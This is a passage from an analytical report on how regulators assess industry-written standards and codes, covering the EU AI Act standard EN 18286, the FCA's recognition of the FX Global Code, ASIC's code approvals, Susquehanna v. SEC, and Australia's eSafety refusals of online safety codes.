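The presumption of conformity extends only to what a standard covers, so companies and courts use Annex Z to see what they may presume. Article 17(1)(j) of the Act, for example, requires providers to have a way of handling communication with authorities. If an authority accuses a provider of having none, the provider could point to the imprecise row and claim the presumption because it followed clauses 4 to 10. A court would then have to search the whole standard for a clause on communication with authorities. With precise rows, the provider can claim the presumption only if the table has an entry for Article 17(1)(j).

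CENELEC's rules therefore require a clause or sub-clause that clearly addresses each legal requirement in the table. If the experts want to include something the law does not require, they must put it in a separate clause and leave it out of Annex Z.

Annex Z serves the same purpose for a standard as a gap analysis does for a code, except that the standard's drafters fill it in themselves. It is a good record of coverage, but a row marked "covered" is only the drafters' claim, so the reviewer still has to read the clause.

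Experts could fairly find some of the checks formalistic, such as CENELEC's preferred order for the rows of Annex Z, which doesn't make products safer. The check on dated references also looks formal, but it helps protect product safety. A standard should normally refer to a dated edition of any other standard that it makes compulsory. If a kettle standard referred to a plug standard without a date, a different committee could weaken the plug standard, and kettles with the weaker plug would be presumed to comply although nobody had reviewed the change. CENELEC allows undated references if they don't affect the essential requirements, or if the experts have considered what a later change would do.

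A more serious limit is that the reviewer must ask whether a test is appropriate, but the checklist can't provide the knowledge needed to answer.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission says that rejection or further revision of standards at the citation stage was "a common situation" when it relied on external consultants. It now hopes to find such problems earlier by sending its own officials to the drafting meetings.

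### Objections from governments and Parliament

Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* lets any member state or the European Parliament formally object to a standard. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not "entirely satisfy" the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults a committee or other experts in the sector and then decides.

If the Commission has not yet cited the standard, it can cite it, cite it with a restriction, or refuse to cite it. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep the citation, add a restriction, or withdraw the citation. It must publish information about its decision and inform the standards organisation, and it can also ask the organisation to revise the standard.

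A restriction lets the Commission cite only the adequate parts of a standard. For example, it could cite the kettle standard without the clause on handle temperature. A manufacturer that followed the whole standard would then be presumed to meet the rules on electric shock, but would have to prove by other means that its handles don't burn people.

The Commission can act on an objection to a standard more easily before the standard is cited in the Official Journal than after. Before citation, the member states' committee only advises, so the Commission can go ahead against its opinion. After citation, a large enough majority of member states can block the Commission's decision. The difficulty of removing a cited standard protects companies that have designed products around it, but it also makes the first assessment more important.

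Companies, consumer groups and individuals cannot object to a standard under Article 11. If they discover that a cited standard allows dangerous products, they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

### Two judgments that changed what citation means

In *James Elliott Construction* (case C-613/14), decided on 27 October 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. Before this ruling, it had long been unclear whether such a standard was law or only a private document that the law mentioned. An Irish builder had blamed cracks in a building on crushed stone from its supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked how to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could answer because the standard was part of EU law.

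The judgment also raised expectations of the Commission by referring to "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations' work and to checks on the final drafts before publication. The Commission accepts this responsibility but distinguishes it from responsibility for technical content. It says it must ensure that a standard agrees with the legislation and that the standards organisations followed the required procedure. If they did, it has no power to interfere with the technical content.

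That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. To decide whether a handle limit of 95 degrees satisfies a safety requirement, an official has to judge the risk of burns, which is a technical question. The Commission is not allowed to write a lower limit into the standard, but it can refuse to cite the standard until the experts lower the limit.

The European Commission lists several steps it took after the 2016 judgment. It wrote guidance for officials on when to cite a standard, and it moved citations from the notices part of the Official Journal to the legislation part. It also lists developing its handbook on standardisation, although the edition it cites dates from 2015. It says it keeps improving its assessments partly "to avoid legal challenges". Avoiding lawsuits is a good reason to check carefully that a standard agrees with the statute, but less of a reason to ask whether products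 that meet the standard hurt fewer people.

The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (case C-588/21 P), followed on 5 March 2024. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and it had refused in order to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. The Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because the standards formed part of EU law and people must have free access to the law.

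CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through national members. Since the judgment, the Commission has accepted that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. A standards organisation that wants the legal benefits of citation must therefore accept that people can get the document from the Commission for free.

The Commission, however, reads the judgment narrowly. It argues that a draft isn't part of EU law because it has no legal effect, and that minutes and experts' contributions never will be. On this reading, the public has a right to see the standard from the day it is cited, but not how the experts arrived at it. This is consistent with the Court's reasoning, which depends on legal effects. It also means the right of access begins only when it is too late to influence the standard.

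### The first standard for the AI Act

For AI, the Commission decided to assess the standards itself instead of using HAS consultants. The AI Office provides most of the expertise, with support from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They use the same checklist as the consultants.

The Commission tried out this arrangement in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards. The Commission says the main problems concerned the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It concluded from the exercise that it had the necessary expertise, but it was assessing its own staff. Finding faults in early drafts is also easier than establishing that a final text has none.

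The Commission had also examined whether an existing international standard would be suitable. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, already described a management system for AI, and adopting it would have saved a great deal of time. The Commission judged it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on what an organisation wants to achieve. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The EDPB objected to EUCROF's use of ISO 27001 on similar grounds, since both standards cover the relevant subject but serve the organisation rather than the people the law protects.

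JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of the standard, "quality" means fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and no longer extends to customers' expectations. The draft has clauses on a strategy for regulatory compliance, staff competence, data management, suppliers, changes to a system after release, monitoring of systems in use and reporting of serious incidents. It applies to providers of any size and in any sector.

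The checklist was evidently designed for products and does not suit a standard for Article 17 very well. One criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. But Article 17 is about the company, and the draft has clauses called "Resources" and "Competence", as any standard on the subject probably must. A reviewer who applied the criterion literally would have to fail every standard that did what Article 17 requires.

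The draft's requirements are also hard to test reproducibly. Two auditors who examine the same company's training records may honestly disagree on whether its staff are competent, whereas two laboratories that tilt the same kettle should agree on whether the lid opened. The draft accepts several ways to verify compliance, including a review of documents, a panel of independent experts and consultation with people the system may affect. These methods are sensible for fundamental rights, which no instrument can measure, but their results depend much more on who does the checking.

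The draft also lets each provider set its own quality objectives, which resembles the manufacturer's choice of handle temperature. It limits that choice by defining a quality objective as a measurable goal that ensures the company consistently meets regulatory requirements. This definition excludes a plainly inadequate goal, but only by referring the company back to the law, which is also the problem with a clause that requires "appropriate" testing.

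Some parts of the draft are only guidance. Annex A describes how to consult people about fundamental rights, but it is "informative", so a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

The formal checks would have caught a wrong cross-reference in the October draft. Its definition of quality cites entry 3.1.27 for the meaning of "regulatory requirements", but that entry defines "scope". The draft contains no compulsory references to other standards, so it avoids the dating problem that leads to a verdict of conditional compliance. It still takes its definition of verification from the draft standard on risk management, which JTC 21 was writing at the same time.

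CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a substantive review between a standard's publication and its citation, which took about three months for EN 18286. Implementing Decision 2026/2274 gave the standard legal effect on 14 October 2026, and the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

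A provider that follows EN 18286 can now presume that its quality management system meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The presumption doesn't extend to the Act's requirements for accuracy, security and suitable training data, which are in other articles and need other standards to support them.

Those standards are late. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The Digital Omnibus, which mentions the "delayed preparation of standards" in Recital 2, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

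Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards fail. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if it received a finished standard and found it deficient.

The Commission's 2025 request covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, so developers of the most capable models have no harmonised standard to follow. This makes the GPAI Code important to them.

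### Who can see how the experts write a standard

Because a cited standard has legal effects, it matters who wrote it and who employs them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued that a few large technology companies dominated JTC 21. In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas or minutes directly.

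The group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and working documents, and the names of the clients that consultants represented. In her opening letter, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2025), asked the Commission about its monitoring of the standards and required it to let her staff inspect documents.

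The answers showed how little anyone outside the committee can find out. JTC 21's online platform lists which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. When participants use information from a meeting that goes beyond the official minutes, the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

The European Commission responded to the charge that industry dominates by citing a 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a consultant with technology companies as clients might well count as independent. The complainant had asked for disclosure of clients for this reason.

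The Commission also argued that the work requires industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are fair, and other interests are also represented on the committee. A small-business organisation leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The EU pays the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and a trade union confederation €366,000. But the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such groups to have influence.

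Outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, and the Greek standards body put the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 online. But readers can't tell from the draft which clauses the experts weakened while writing it, or at whose request. That history would help an assessor decide which clauses to examine most closely.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting between her staff and the Commission to explore whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards organisations. She closed the case on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, and that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves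 them. When she closed the case, EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to complete that review, had been in the Official Journal for only six weeks.

Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency and suggested how. The European Ombudsman's office publicised the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Because she had cleared the Commission, her suggestions carry less force than the formal recommendation an Ombudsman can make after finding maladministration.

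The review is also weak on independence. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. Five work in the AI Office unit that supervises the application of the AI Act and supplies expertise for the final assessment. Officials who have spent two years explaining the Act to the experts will know the standard very well, but they may find it awkward to reject a text that follows their own explanations. The rules for HAS consultants kept the drafting and the judgment further apart, because consultants may clarify their comments but not help build a consensus.

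The Commission would find it hard to make standard-setting more transparent by withholding citation, because Article 10(6) obliges it to cite a standard that satisfies the law, even one that experts wrote in private. It has more influence at the start, when it drafts the request and decides on grants. The 2025 request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society, and a future request could require them to publish who the experts work for.

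## How do financial regulators judge codes written by the industry?

The European Commission has to cite a harmonised standard that satisfies the law, but Britain's FCA can decline an industry body's request to recognise a code, either because the code falls short or because the FCA has other priorities.

The FCA also wrote the duty in question, which is Rule 5 of its conduct rules for individuals. Rule 5 requires most staff of banks and other authorised firms to observe proper standards of market conduct, even in activities that need no FCA authorisation, such as trading currencies for immediate delivery, trading physical oil and some lending to small businesses. Detailed rules show what proper standards are in regulated markets, but traders in unregulated markets have to judge for themselves.

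An official review in 2014 and 2015, after scandals over currency trading and the LIBOR interest-rate benchmark, found that earlier industry codes had been ineffective because they gave traders little guidance, were rarely updated and lacked effective enforcement. The review recommended that the FCA give codes "teeth", and the FCA set up its recognition scheme in 2018.

### The FCA's recognition criteria

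A code's writers have to apply to the FCA for recognition. The FCA doesn't help to draft codes, although it may offer its views. In policy statement PS18/18, the FCA (2018) requires a code to help markets function well and to advance at least one of three further aims: protecting consumers, protecting the integrity of the financial system, and promoting competition.

A code must also meet five other conditions:

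- It deals with matters that binding rules do not already cover.
- It is an effort to define, set or raise standards, and its authors considered the views of the people it affects.
- People other than the authors had a chance to criticise it, and the authors considered what they said.
- Anyone can obtain and use it free of charge.
- It does not condone practices that the FCA has objected to or would expect to object to.

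A code could meet all five and still set a low standard. The criteria closest to an assessment of adequacy are only things a code "should aim to" do. It should state the proper standard clearly, practically and unambiguously, have wide support, and cover the significant issues a reader would expect. Its standards should be broadly comparable with those in similar markets and match what knowledgeable, experienced and reasonable people in the market would consider proper.

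That last criterion tests sufficiency, but it depends on the opinion of experienced traders, who may think a bad habit proper if it is common enough. The word "reasonable" gives the FCA some room to disagree, as does the ban on condoning practices the FCA objects to.

The FCA's criteria barely address whether compliance with a code can be checked. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation wanted codes to have an independent method of monitoring and enforcement, but the FCA did not add this to its criteria. It can therefore recognise a code that nobody monitors, whereas a data protection authority can't approve a private-sector code without a monitoring body.

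The FCA first planned to consult only the Bank of England and its own statutory panels before recognising a code. After trade bodies and lawyers asked for more openness, it agreed to consult the public each time. It asks respondents only whether it should recognise the code, because the code's authors are responsible for the content. A respondent who finds one clause too weak can argue against recognition but can't expect the FCA to rewrite the clause.

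Recognition applies to a code's text on a particular date and lasts three years. Some respondents wanted a longer or indefinite period because codes take long to write. The FCA kept the limit to make authors review their codes regularly. It can withdraw recognition early if a code no longer represents proper standards, and it promised to list any codes that lose recognition.

The FCA does not list the codes it refuses. It argued that a refusal may reflect its own priorities rather than the code's quality, so a list wouldn't help people identify proper standards. If a code fails on substance, the FCA explains the problem to those who wrote it and may publish a statement about the practice that concerns it. Other industries therefore learn little about what makes a code fail, and the same is true of refused data protection codes.

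Recognition also doesn't mean that the FCA checks whether firms follow the code, and it expects firms to train and monitor their own staff. The FCA says it will "usually not take action" over conduct in unregulated markets that it considers in line with a recognised code.

Some respondents wanted the FCA to confirm that anyone following a recognised code met Rule 5. The FCA refused because industry codes are sometimes high-level and don't usually use legal language. It expects people to follow the spirit of a code as well as the letter. The FCA can therefore still act if a recognised code proves to have a gap, which makes a light assessment easier to defend.

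### The FX Global Code

The FX Global Code sets standards for the wholesale currency market, including how dealers handle orders and share information. Central banks produced it with support from a group of market participants, although the FCA calls it an industry code. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee, which brings together central banks and market participants, has maintained it since 2017.

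In *Quarterly Consultation No 23* (2018), the FCA assesses the code in a table of about a page that pairs the recognition criteria with short answers. One answer is that the code sets standards for the kinds of misconduct that the official review and the FCA's own work on currency trading had identified. This is a good way to check coverage, because a record of what traders did wrong is specific enough to compare a code with, and the phrase "proper standards" is too vague.

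The FCA's other answers are weaker. On outside scrutiny, it conceded that there had been "no formal public consultation", but noted that many participants had helped to develop the code and that the market could comment on an interim version. On comparability, it wrote that this code had served as a benchmark for other market codes, which is evidence of its influence but not of its strictness. The FCA gave no answer on comparability for the UK Money Markets Code, which it assessed at the same time.

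The FCA relied on the views of experienced people from central banks, dealers, their clients and market associations as evidence that the FX Global Code represents good practice. These were largely the groups that had developed the code. The FCA did not quote any provision of the code in the table and explain why following it would amount to proper conduct.

The public consultation did little to test the assessment. The FCA's *Recognition of codes* (2019) reports that all eleven responses came from firms, banks and trade bodies and agreed that both codes met the criteria. The FCA recognised the codes on 26 June 2019, according to the Bank of England's *FCA recognises the FX Global and UK Money Markets Codes* (2019).

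When the FCA recognised a revised version on 19 November 2021, it looked more closely at the content, particularly at "last look". In this practice, a dealer that quotes a currency price electronically keeps the right to reject a client's order for a brief moment after the client accepts the price. The dealer can use that moment to check that the price is still current and the order is valid.

Suppose a dealer offers euros at $1.1000, a client clicks to buy, and the dealer waits a tenth of a second longer than its checks require. If the euro rises to $1.1002 in that time, the dealer rejects the order and avoids a loss. If the euro falls to $1.0998, the dealer accepts, and the client pays more than the euros are now worth.

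In its 2021 announcement, the FCA said that any delay longer than price and validity checks require is "not consistent" with the FX Global Code, whatever a dealer calls it. It also said that dealers who pre-hedge, meaning they trade ahead of a client's expected order, must tell clients enough to understand how this could affect their orders, and must control conflicts of interest and access to confidential information. The FCA had confirmed these interpretations with the committee responsible for the code and with the London Bullion Market Association, which maintains a similar code for precious metals.

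In PS18/18, the FCA said it would not give interpretive guidance on code provisions. Its 2021 statement looks very much like interpretive guidance, but it was a sensible exception. If the FCA had recognised the code without comment, a dealer could have argued that a recognised code allowed the extra delay. The FCA dealt with this possible weakness by agreeing on a reading with the code's authors, without having the code redrafted.

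The FCA recognised the 2024 version of the FX Global Code from 4 November 2025 to 3 November 2028. The Bank of England welcomed the decision in *FCA recognises the revised FX Global Code and UK Money Markets Code* (2025) and pointed to more than 1,300 statements of commitment. Lambert was less comfortable in the trade press article *UK Regulator Renews Recognition of FX Global Code* (2025), writing that the FCA had issued no formal statement with the renewal and that asymmetric hold times were still a feature of the market, especially on platforms with several dealers.

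If Lambert is right, some dealers still do something that the FCA considers contrary to the code. That doesn't make the code inadequate, but at a renewal a regulator can check whether a clause has changed anyone's behaviour, which it can't do when it first assesses a code. The FCA has made this harder by deciding not to supervise firms against the code.

### Why the lending standards left the FCA's list

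In 2023, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the FCA also recognised standards for lending to businesses. The Lending Standards Board (LSB), which was responsible for the standards, checked whether lenders followed them. The FCA doesn't require such independent monitoring.

The largest banks withdrew from the standards in 2024 and 2025, citing the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA requirements introduced in 2023 to protect retail customers. The Lending Standards Board (LSB) replied in its final report, *Mind the Gap* (2025), that the Duty was never designed for business lending, much of which is outside the FCA's remit. Without the big banks, smaller lenders found it harder to justify taking part. The LSB closed on 31 October 2025, and the FCA removed the standards from its list because the organisation no longer existed.

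The standards lost FCA recognition because the firms they were meant to restrain could leave, and the organisation that maintained them couldn't survive without those firms. The FCA never found the standards themselves inadequate.

In its most recent review of the standards, the LSB had found 102 areas of non-compliance, an average of 6.4 for each registered firm. Thirty percent of its findings concerned customers in financial difficulty. The LSB wanted to show that its work mattered, but an assessor could not discover such failures just by reading a code.

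### How ASIC approves codes in Australia

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has a useful test for arguments like the banks'. An industry that wants to drop a clause from an approved code because the law already covers the subject must show that the legal requirement is at least as demanding, covers at least as many firms, benefits at least as many people, and carries remedies and sanctions that are at least as strong. The British banks' argument would have failed this test because the Consumer Duty does not protect many of the small businesses that the lending standards protected.

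ASIC sets out this test in Regulatory Guide 183, *Codes of conduct for the financial services and credit sectors* (2025). It treats a code as a set of enforceable rules and its own approval as a signal that consumers can rely on them. The FCA's recognition mainly reassures people who work in finance. This difference may explain why ASIC examines enforcement much more closely than the FCA does.

By law, every approved code must meet two conditions. Any provision that is inconsistent with the financial laws ASIC administers must demand more of firms and give consumers a better result, without preventing firms from obeying the law. ASIC and the applicant must have agreed on any "enforceable code provisions", and those provisions must be legally effective.

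ASIC then considers together whether anyone can enforce the code against the firms that subscribe to it, whether the applicant has effective systems for monitoring compliance and publishing the results, and whether the applicant keeps an accurate public list of subscribers. ASIC expects an independent administrator with adequate resources and the power to impose sanctions. It also encourages firms to write the code into their contracts with customers, who could then sue over a breach.

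ASIC has added its own criteria. The code should be a body of rules in plain language, not a guideline on a single issue, and it should go beyond existing law or clarify it. If the code has operated for more than five years, someone independent must have reviewed it. A new version should not reduce consumers' benefits or weaken enforcement overall.

The applicant has to show that its code meets the criteria. ASIC expects a table that addresses each criterion, along with the code's history, sample contracts and details of the administrator's resources. If the applicant rejected a recommendation from an independent review, it has to explain why. ASIC approves the code by legislative instrument, which generally goes before Parliament, where members can disallow it.

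Breaching an enforceable code provision breaks the law, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can seek a financial penalty in court. To be enforceable, a provision must be a commitment to a person about dealings with that person, and breaking it must be likely to cause them significant and direct harm. A bank's promise to release a guarantor within a fixed period might qualify, but a promise to "support its communities" would probably be too broad.

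No approved code contained an enforceable provision when ASIC published its guide in December 2025. One respondent to the draft guide wanted such provisions to be compulsory where consumers can suffer serious harm, while another worried about double penalties. ASIC (2025) replied that it can't require them, because the applicant has to agree to them. An industry has little reason to agree to provisions that carry penalties, particularly as ASIC doesn't usually refuse a code for lacking them.

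ASIC can influence a code's content through its approval process, as it did with the new Banking Code it approved in 2024. The Australian Banking Association, which owns the code, had it independently reviewed in 2021. ASIC then held a public consultation on the revised text from November 2023 to January 2024, in which respondents pointed out what ASIC called "critical gaps". The association agreed to changes before ASIC approved the code, which took effect on 28 February 2025.

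The new code treats businesses with total borrowings of up to A$5 million as small, up from A$3 million, which extends its protection to another 10,000 businesses. It also broadens the definition of financial difficulty and gives more protection to people who guarantee loans. ASIC made sure the banks' existing promise to act with the care and skill of a "diligent and prudent banker" stayed in the code.

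In its announcement, ASIC (2024) gave three grounds for approval. The code binds the association's members and forms part of their contracts with customers, it was written with open consultation, and a compliance committee can investigate banks and impose sanctions. These are good reasons to believe that customers can hold banks to the code, but they don't show whether its protections are strong enough. ASIC had dealt with that question in its discussions with the association, and it doesn't explain in the announcement why A$5 million is the right limit.

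Contractual enforcement may spread to insurance. In October 2026, Libatique reported in *Insurers face legally binding Code obligations for first time* that ASIC had received a revised General Insurance Code that customers could enforce as part of their contracts.

### Susquehanna v. SEC

In the United States, stock exchanges and clearing houses are self-regulatory organisations, which write rules that bind their members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally has to approve changes to these rules. Members must follow approved rules, unlike the FX Global Code, which a British trader can decline to follow, so a poor assessment by the SEC does more damage.

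The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) stands between the buyers and sellers of options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. If one side fails to pay, OCC must cover the loss. Regulators had designated OCC as systemically important, and OCC wanted more capital. Five exchanges owned it, but rival exchanges also depended on it.

Under OCC's capital plan, its owners would supply new capital and receive dividends, and OCC would change how it calculated fees and refunds. The owners therefore stood to gain from a plan that the clearing house's users would help pay for. OCC put the plan into effect in 2015, and the SEC approved it in February 2016. The trading firm Susquehanna International Group and exchanges that owned no shares in OCC challenged the approval in court.

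The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case in March 2017 and ruled against the SEC on 8 August. According to Leisinger's (2017) summary of the judgment, the SEC had not made specific findings that the plan avoided undue burdens, protected investors and the public, and did not discriminate among the parties. It had accepted OCC's own conclusions with very little evidence of their basis.

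Chief Judge Merrick Garland (2017) wrote in *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities & Exchange Commission* that the SEC had "effectively abdicated" its responsibility to OCC. The court said that the SEC "should have critically reviewed OCC's analysis or performed its own", a passage the SEC (2019) later quoted. The court sent the case back so that the SEC could do the reasoning it had left out, without deciding whether the plan was good or bad.

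Eighteen months later, in February 2019, the SEC disapproved the plan. OCC's by-laws required it to notify exchanges that were not shareholders promptly about certain matters of competitive importance. The SEC concluded that it lacked enough information to determine that OCC had followed its own rules when it adopted the plan. By then the plan had been in effect for about four years, because neither the SEC nor the court had suspended it during the challenge.

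### What an applicant's own analysis can prove

The judgment doesn't prevent a regulator from using the applicant's analysis. Ignoring that analysis would be wasteful, because the applicant usually knows the most about its own business. But the regulator has to check the reasoning instead of repeating the conclusion.

Suppose a clearing house tells its regulator that a 10 percent dividend is reasonable because its board took advice from bankers and approved it. The advice and approval are evidence that the board was careful. To judge the dividend itself, the regulator would need to find out what investors earn on similarly risky investments, redo the bankers' calculation, and ask the clearing house to respond to its critics' figures. The regulator could do this without writing a rival capital plan.

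The FCA similarly relied on the experience of the people behind the FX Global Code to infer that the code represented good practice. The inference is equally weak in both countries, even though an American court's reading of an American statute doesn't bind the FCA. The FCA's recognition of the code commits it to much less than the SEC's approval did. A regulator that attached a presumption of conformity to a code on such evidence would be taking a much bigger risk.

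The SEC eventually disapproved OCC's plan because the information before it did not support the finding it needed to make. It did not find that OCC had broken its by-laws or that the plan had hurt anyone. ASIC likewise leaves it to the applicant to prove its case. If a regulator approved codes whenever it couldn't find a fault, applicants would benefit from disclosing less.

Regulators can reasonably object that they don't have time to investigate everything. The New York Stock Exchange alone submitted 91 rule filings to the SEC in 2016. A change to a form doesn't need the same scrutiny as a plan that pays dividends to its authors, so a regulator should concentrate on provisions that benefit their authors at someone else's expense.

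A regulator can't count on opponents to find a code's problems. OCC's plan had well-funded opponents who used the clearing house and were willing to sue. But clients who lose a fraction of a cent on a delayed currency trade may never notice, and none of the eleven responses on the FCA's first two codes raised a concern. ASIC's guide partly allows for this lack of criticism. ASIC is more likely to hold its own public consultation if the code's owner has consulted too little or has not fully adopted an independent reviewer's recommendations.

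## On what grounds did Australia's online safety regulator refuse industry codes?

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, refused two industry codes in 2023 and published her reasons, unlike the FCA, which keeps its refusals off its list. Her office, eSafety, also published her earlier letters telling the industry what its drafts lacked.

### "Appropriate community safeguards"

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations write codes for eight sections of the online industry, such as social media, search engines and app stores. The Commissioner may register a code only if she is satisfied that it "provides appropriate community safeguards" for each matter it covers that is of substantial relevance to the community (Australian Government, 2021). The association must also represent its section of the industry, consult the Commissioner, and give companies and the public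 at least 30 days to comment on a draft.

A registered code binds every company in its section, including those outside the association. If a company breaks the code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply, and a company that ignores the direction risks a civil penalty.

The Act does not define "appropriate", and it imposes no general duty of care to compare a code with. Instead, the Commissioner sends the associations a notice of the matters their code should deal with, and her staff check the draft against that list. The first matter in the 2022 notice was that companies should have "scalable and effective" ways to detect and prevent the distribution and storage of the worst illegal material, and access to it. The regulator therefore wrote much of the standard itself. eSafety's *Submission to inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025) adds that a code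 must deal with emerging harms as well as current ones.

### What the first drafts lacked

In November 2022, six associations submitted eight draft codes covering material that Australia's classification scheme would ban, including child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. Inman Grant told the associations on 9 February 2023 that the drafts were unlikely to qualify for registration, according to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*.

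eSafety's letter on the messaging code, *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), is effectively a gap analysis. The code covered email, instant messaging, dating services and online games. One gap was that the draft protected "Australian end-users", which it defined by residence, while the Act protects end-users in Australia. A tourist in Sydney would have had no protection. The associations later fixed this by changing the definition.

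Other gaps concerned what companies had to do. Among high-risk services, only very large ones had to look for known child sexual abuse material, meaning images and videos that specialists have already verified. Providers of encrypted messaging, and of services such as email where users need each other's contact details, needed procedures for dealing with users who broke their rules, but didn't have to use those procedures. Similarly, eSafety pointed out that a company could comply with the draft for apps and websites by publishing a policy and never acting on it.

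Inman Grant treated enforceability as part of the test, so the drafts also had to be verifiable. The drafts gave many companies six months to answer a request for a compliance report, and none of those reports would have been due until 18 months after registration. She wanted them within two months. She also worried that companies would underestimate their risk, because the drafts let them decide how much weight to give each risk factor. A website that put itself in the lowest tier would have had almost no obligations.

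Inman Grant looked at what companies already did to decide what she could reasonably expect of them. More than 200 organisations used PhotoDNA, a tool for finding copies of known abuse images. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed voluntary principles on child sexual exploitation that went further than the draft codes, which is strong evidence that large companies could do more than the drafts required. The evidence is weaker for small companies, although she noted that they could use open-source tools and shared databases.

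The letter on messaging ended with eleven changes. Inman Grant had no power to amend a code, but giving instructions this specific comes close to drafting one. She refused to promise that a code with all the changes would pass, which kept her role somewhat separate from drafting.

### The two refusals

The associations resubmitted all eight codes on 31 March 2023, and Inman Grant announced her decisions two months later.

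| Code | Outcome | Rules in force from |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, app stores, hosting, internet carriage, equipment | Registered in June 2023 | 16 December 2023 |
| Search engines | Decision postponed; revised code registered in September 2023 | March 2024 |
| Messaging ("relevant electronic services") | Refused on 31 May 2023 | 22 December 2024, under a standard |
| Apps and websites ("designated internet services") | Refused on 31 May 2023 | 22 December 2024, under a standard |

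eSafety refused the apps and websites code mainly because it did not require online file and photo storage services, such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive, to detect and remove known child sexual abuse and pro-terror material (*Summary of Reasons*, 2023). The code did require high-risk websites to detect known abuse material, so the associations had accepted the measure but left out a type of service that offenders use.

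Storage companies also did not have to invest in ways to disrupt and deter new abuse material, which no database yet contains. They did not have to enforce their own policies if they considered themselves unable to review what users stored. eSafety accepted that some companies could not review it, but feared that they would treat their current design as fixed even where changes were feasible. Those companies could at least make enquiries or warn the user.

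The associations answered that they could not agree to detection in storage services "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". eSafety replied that the usual tools do not look at a file's content. They compute a digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of known material. eSafety's later fact sheet, *Draft Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2023), cites a false positive rate for PhotoDNA of one in 50 billion, a figure from Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped to develop the tool.

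This is a good answer to people who fear that a stranger will look through their holiday photos, but a weaker one to people who object to a company automatically checking every private file, however accurately. eSafety's evidence of harm also covered more than the private storage in dispute. The research it cited on the sites that distributors of abuse images use most included public image hosts, where anyone with the link can see a picture. eSafety did point out, however, that offenders share their passwords to private storage accounts.

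The messaging code had a similar gap. eSafety said it did not require email services and some partly encrypted messaging services to detect known abuse material, although they could take steps to do so. Inman Grant called such requirements "non-negotiable".

### How AI overtook the search engine code

Inman Grant neither registered nor refused the search engine code in May 2023. Microsoft and Google had announced that they were adding generative AI to their search engines, and the code did not cover this. She wrote in The Policymaker's *Safeguarding the future* that the announcements made her see search engines "differently".

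The associations had written the code for services that find and rank other people's pages, which can reduce harm by moving a page down the results or removing the link. A search engine with generative AI can also generate its own answers, in which case there may be no page to remove. The ban on abuse material already extended to synthetic images, so the gap was in the functions the code covered. An official who compared the draft only with the notice of April 2022 could easily have missed this gap, because the notice predated the announcements.

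Codes take effect six months after registration. Inman Grant says in eSafety's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse* that the original code "would have been out of date before it commenced".

The associations submitted a revised code in July, received more comments and submitted another version on 14 August, which eSafety registered in September. The code now defined "search functionality" and "search results" to include features that use AI. It required search companies to take appropriate steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-written answers, reduce the risks of synthetic material, and make clear when a user was dealing with AI.

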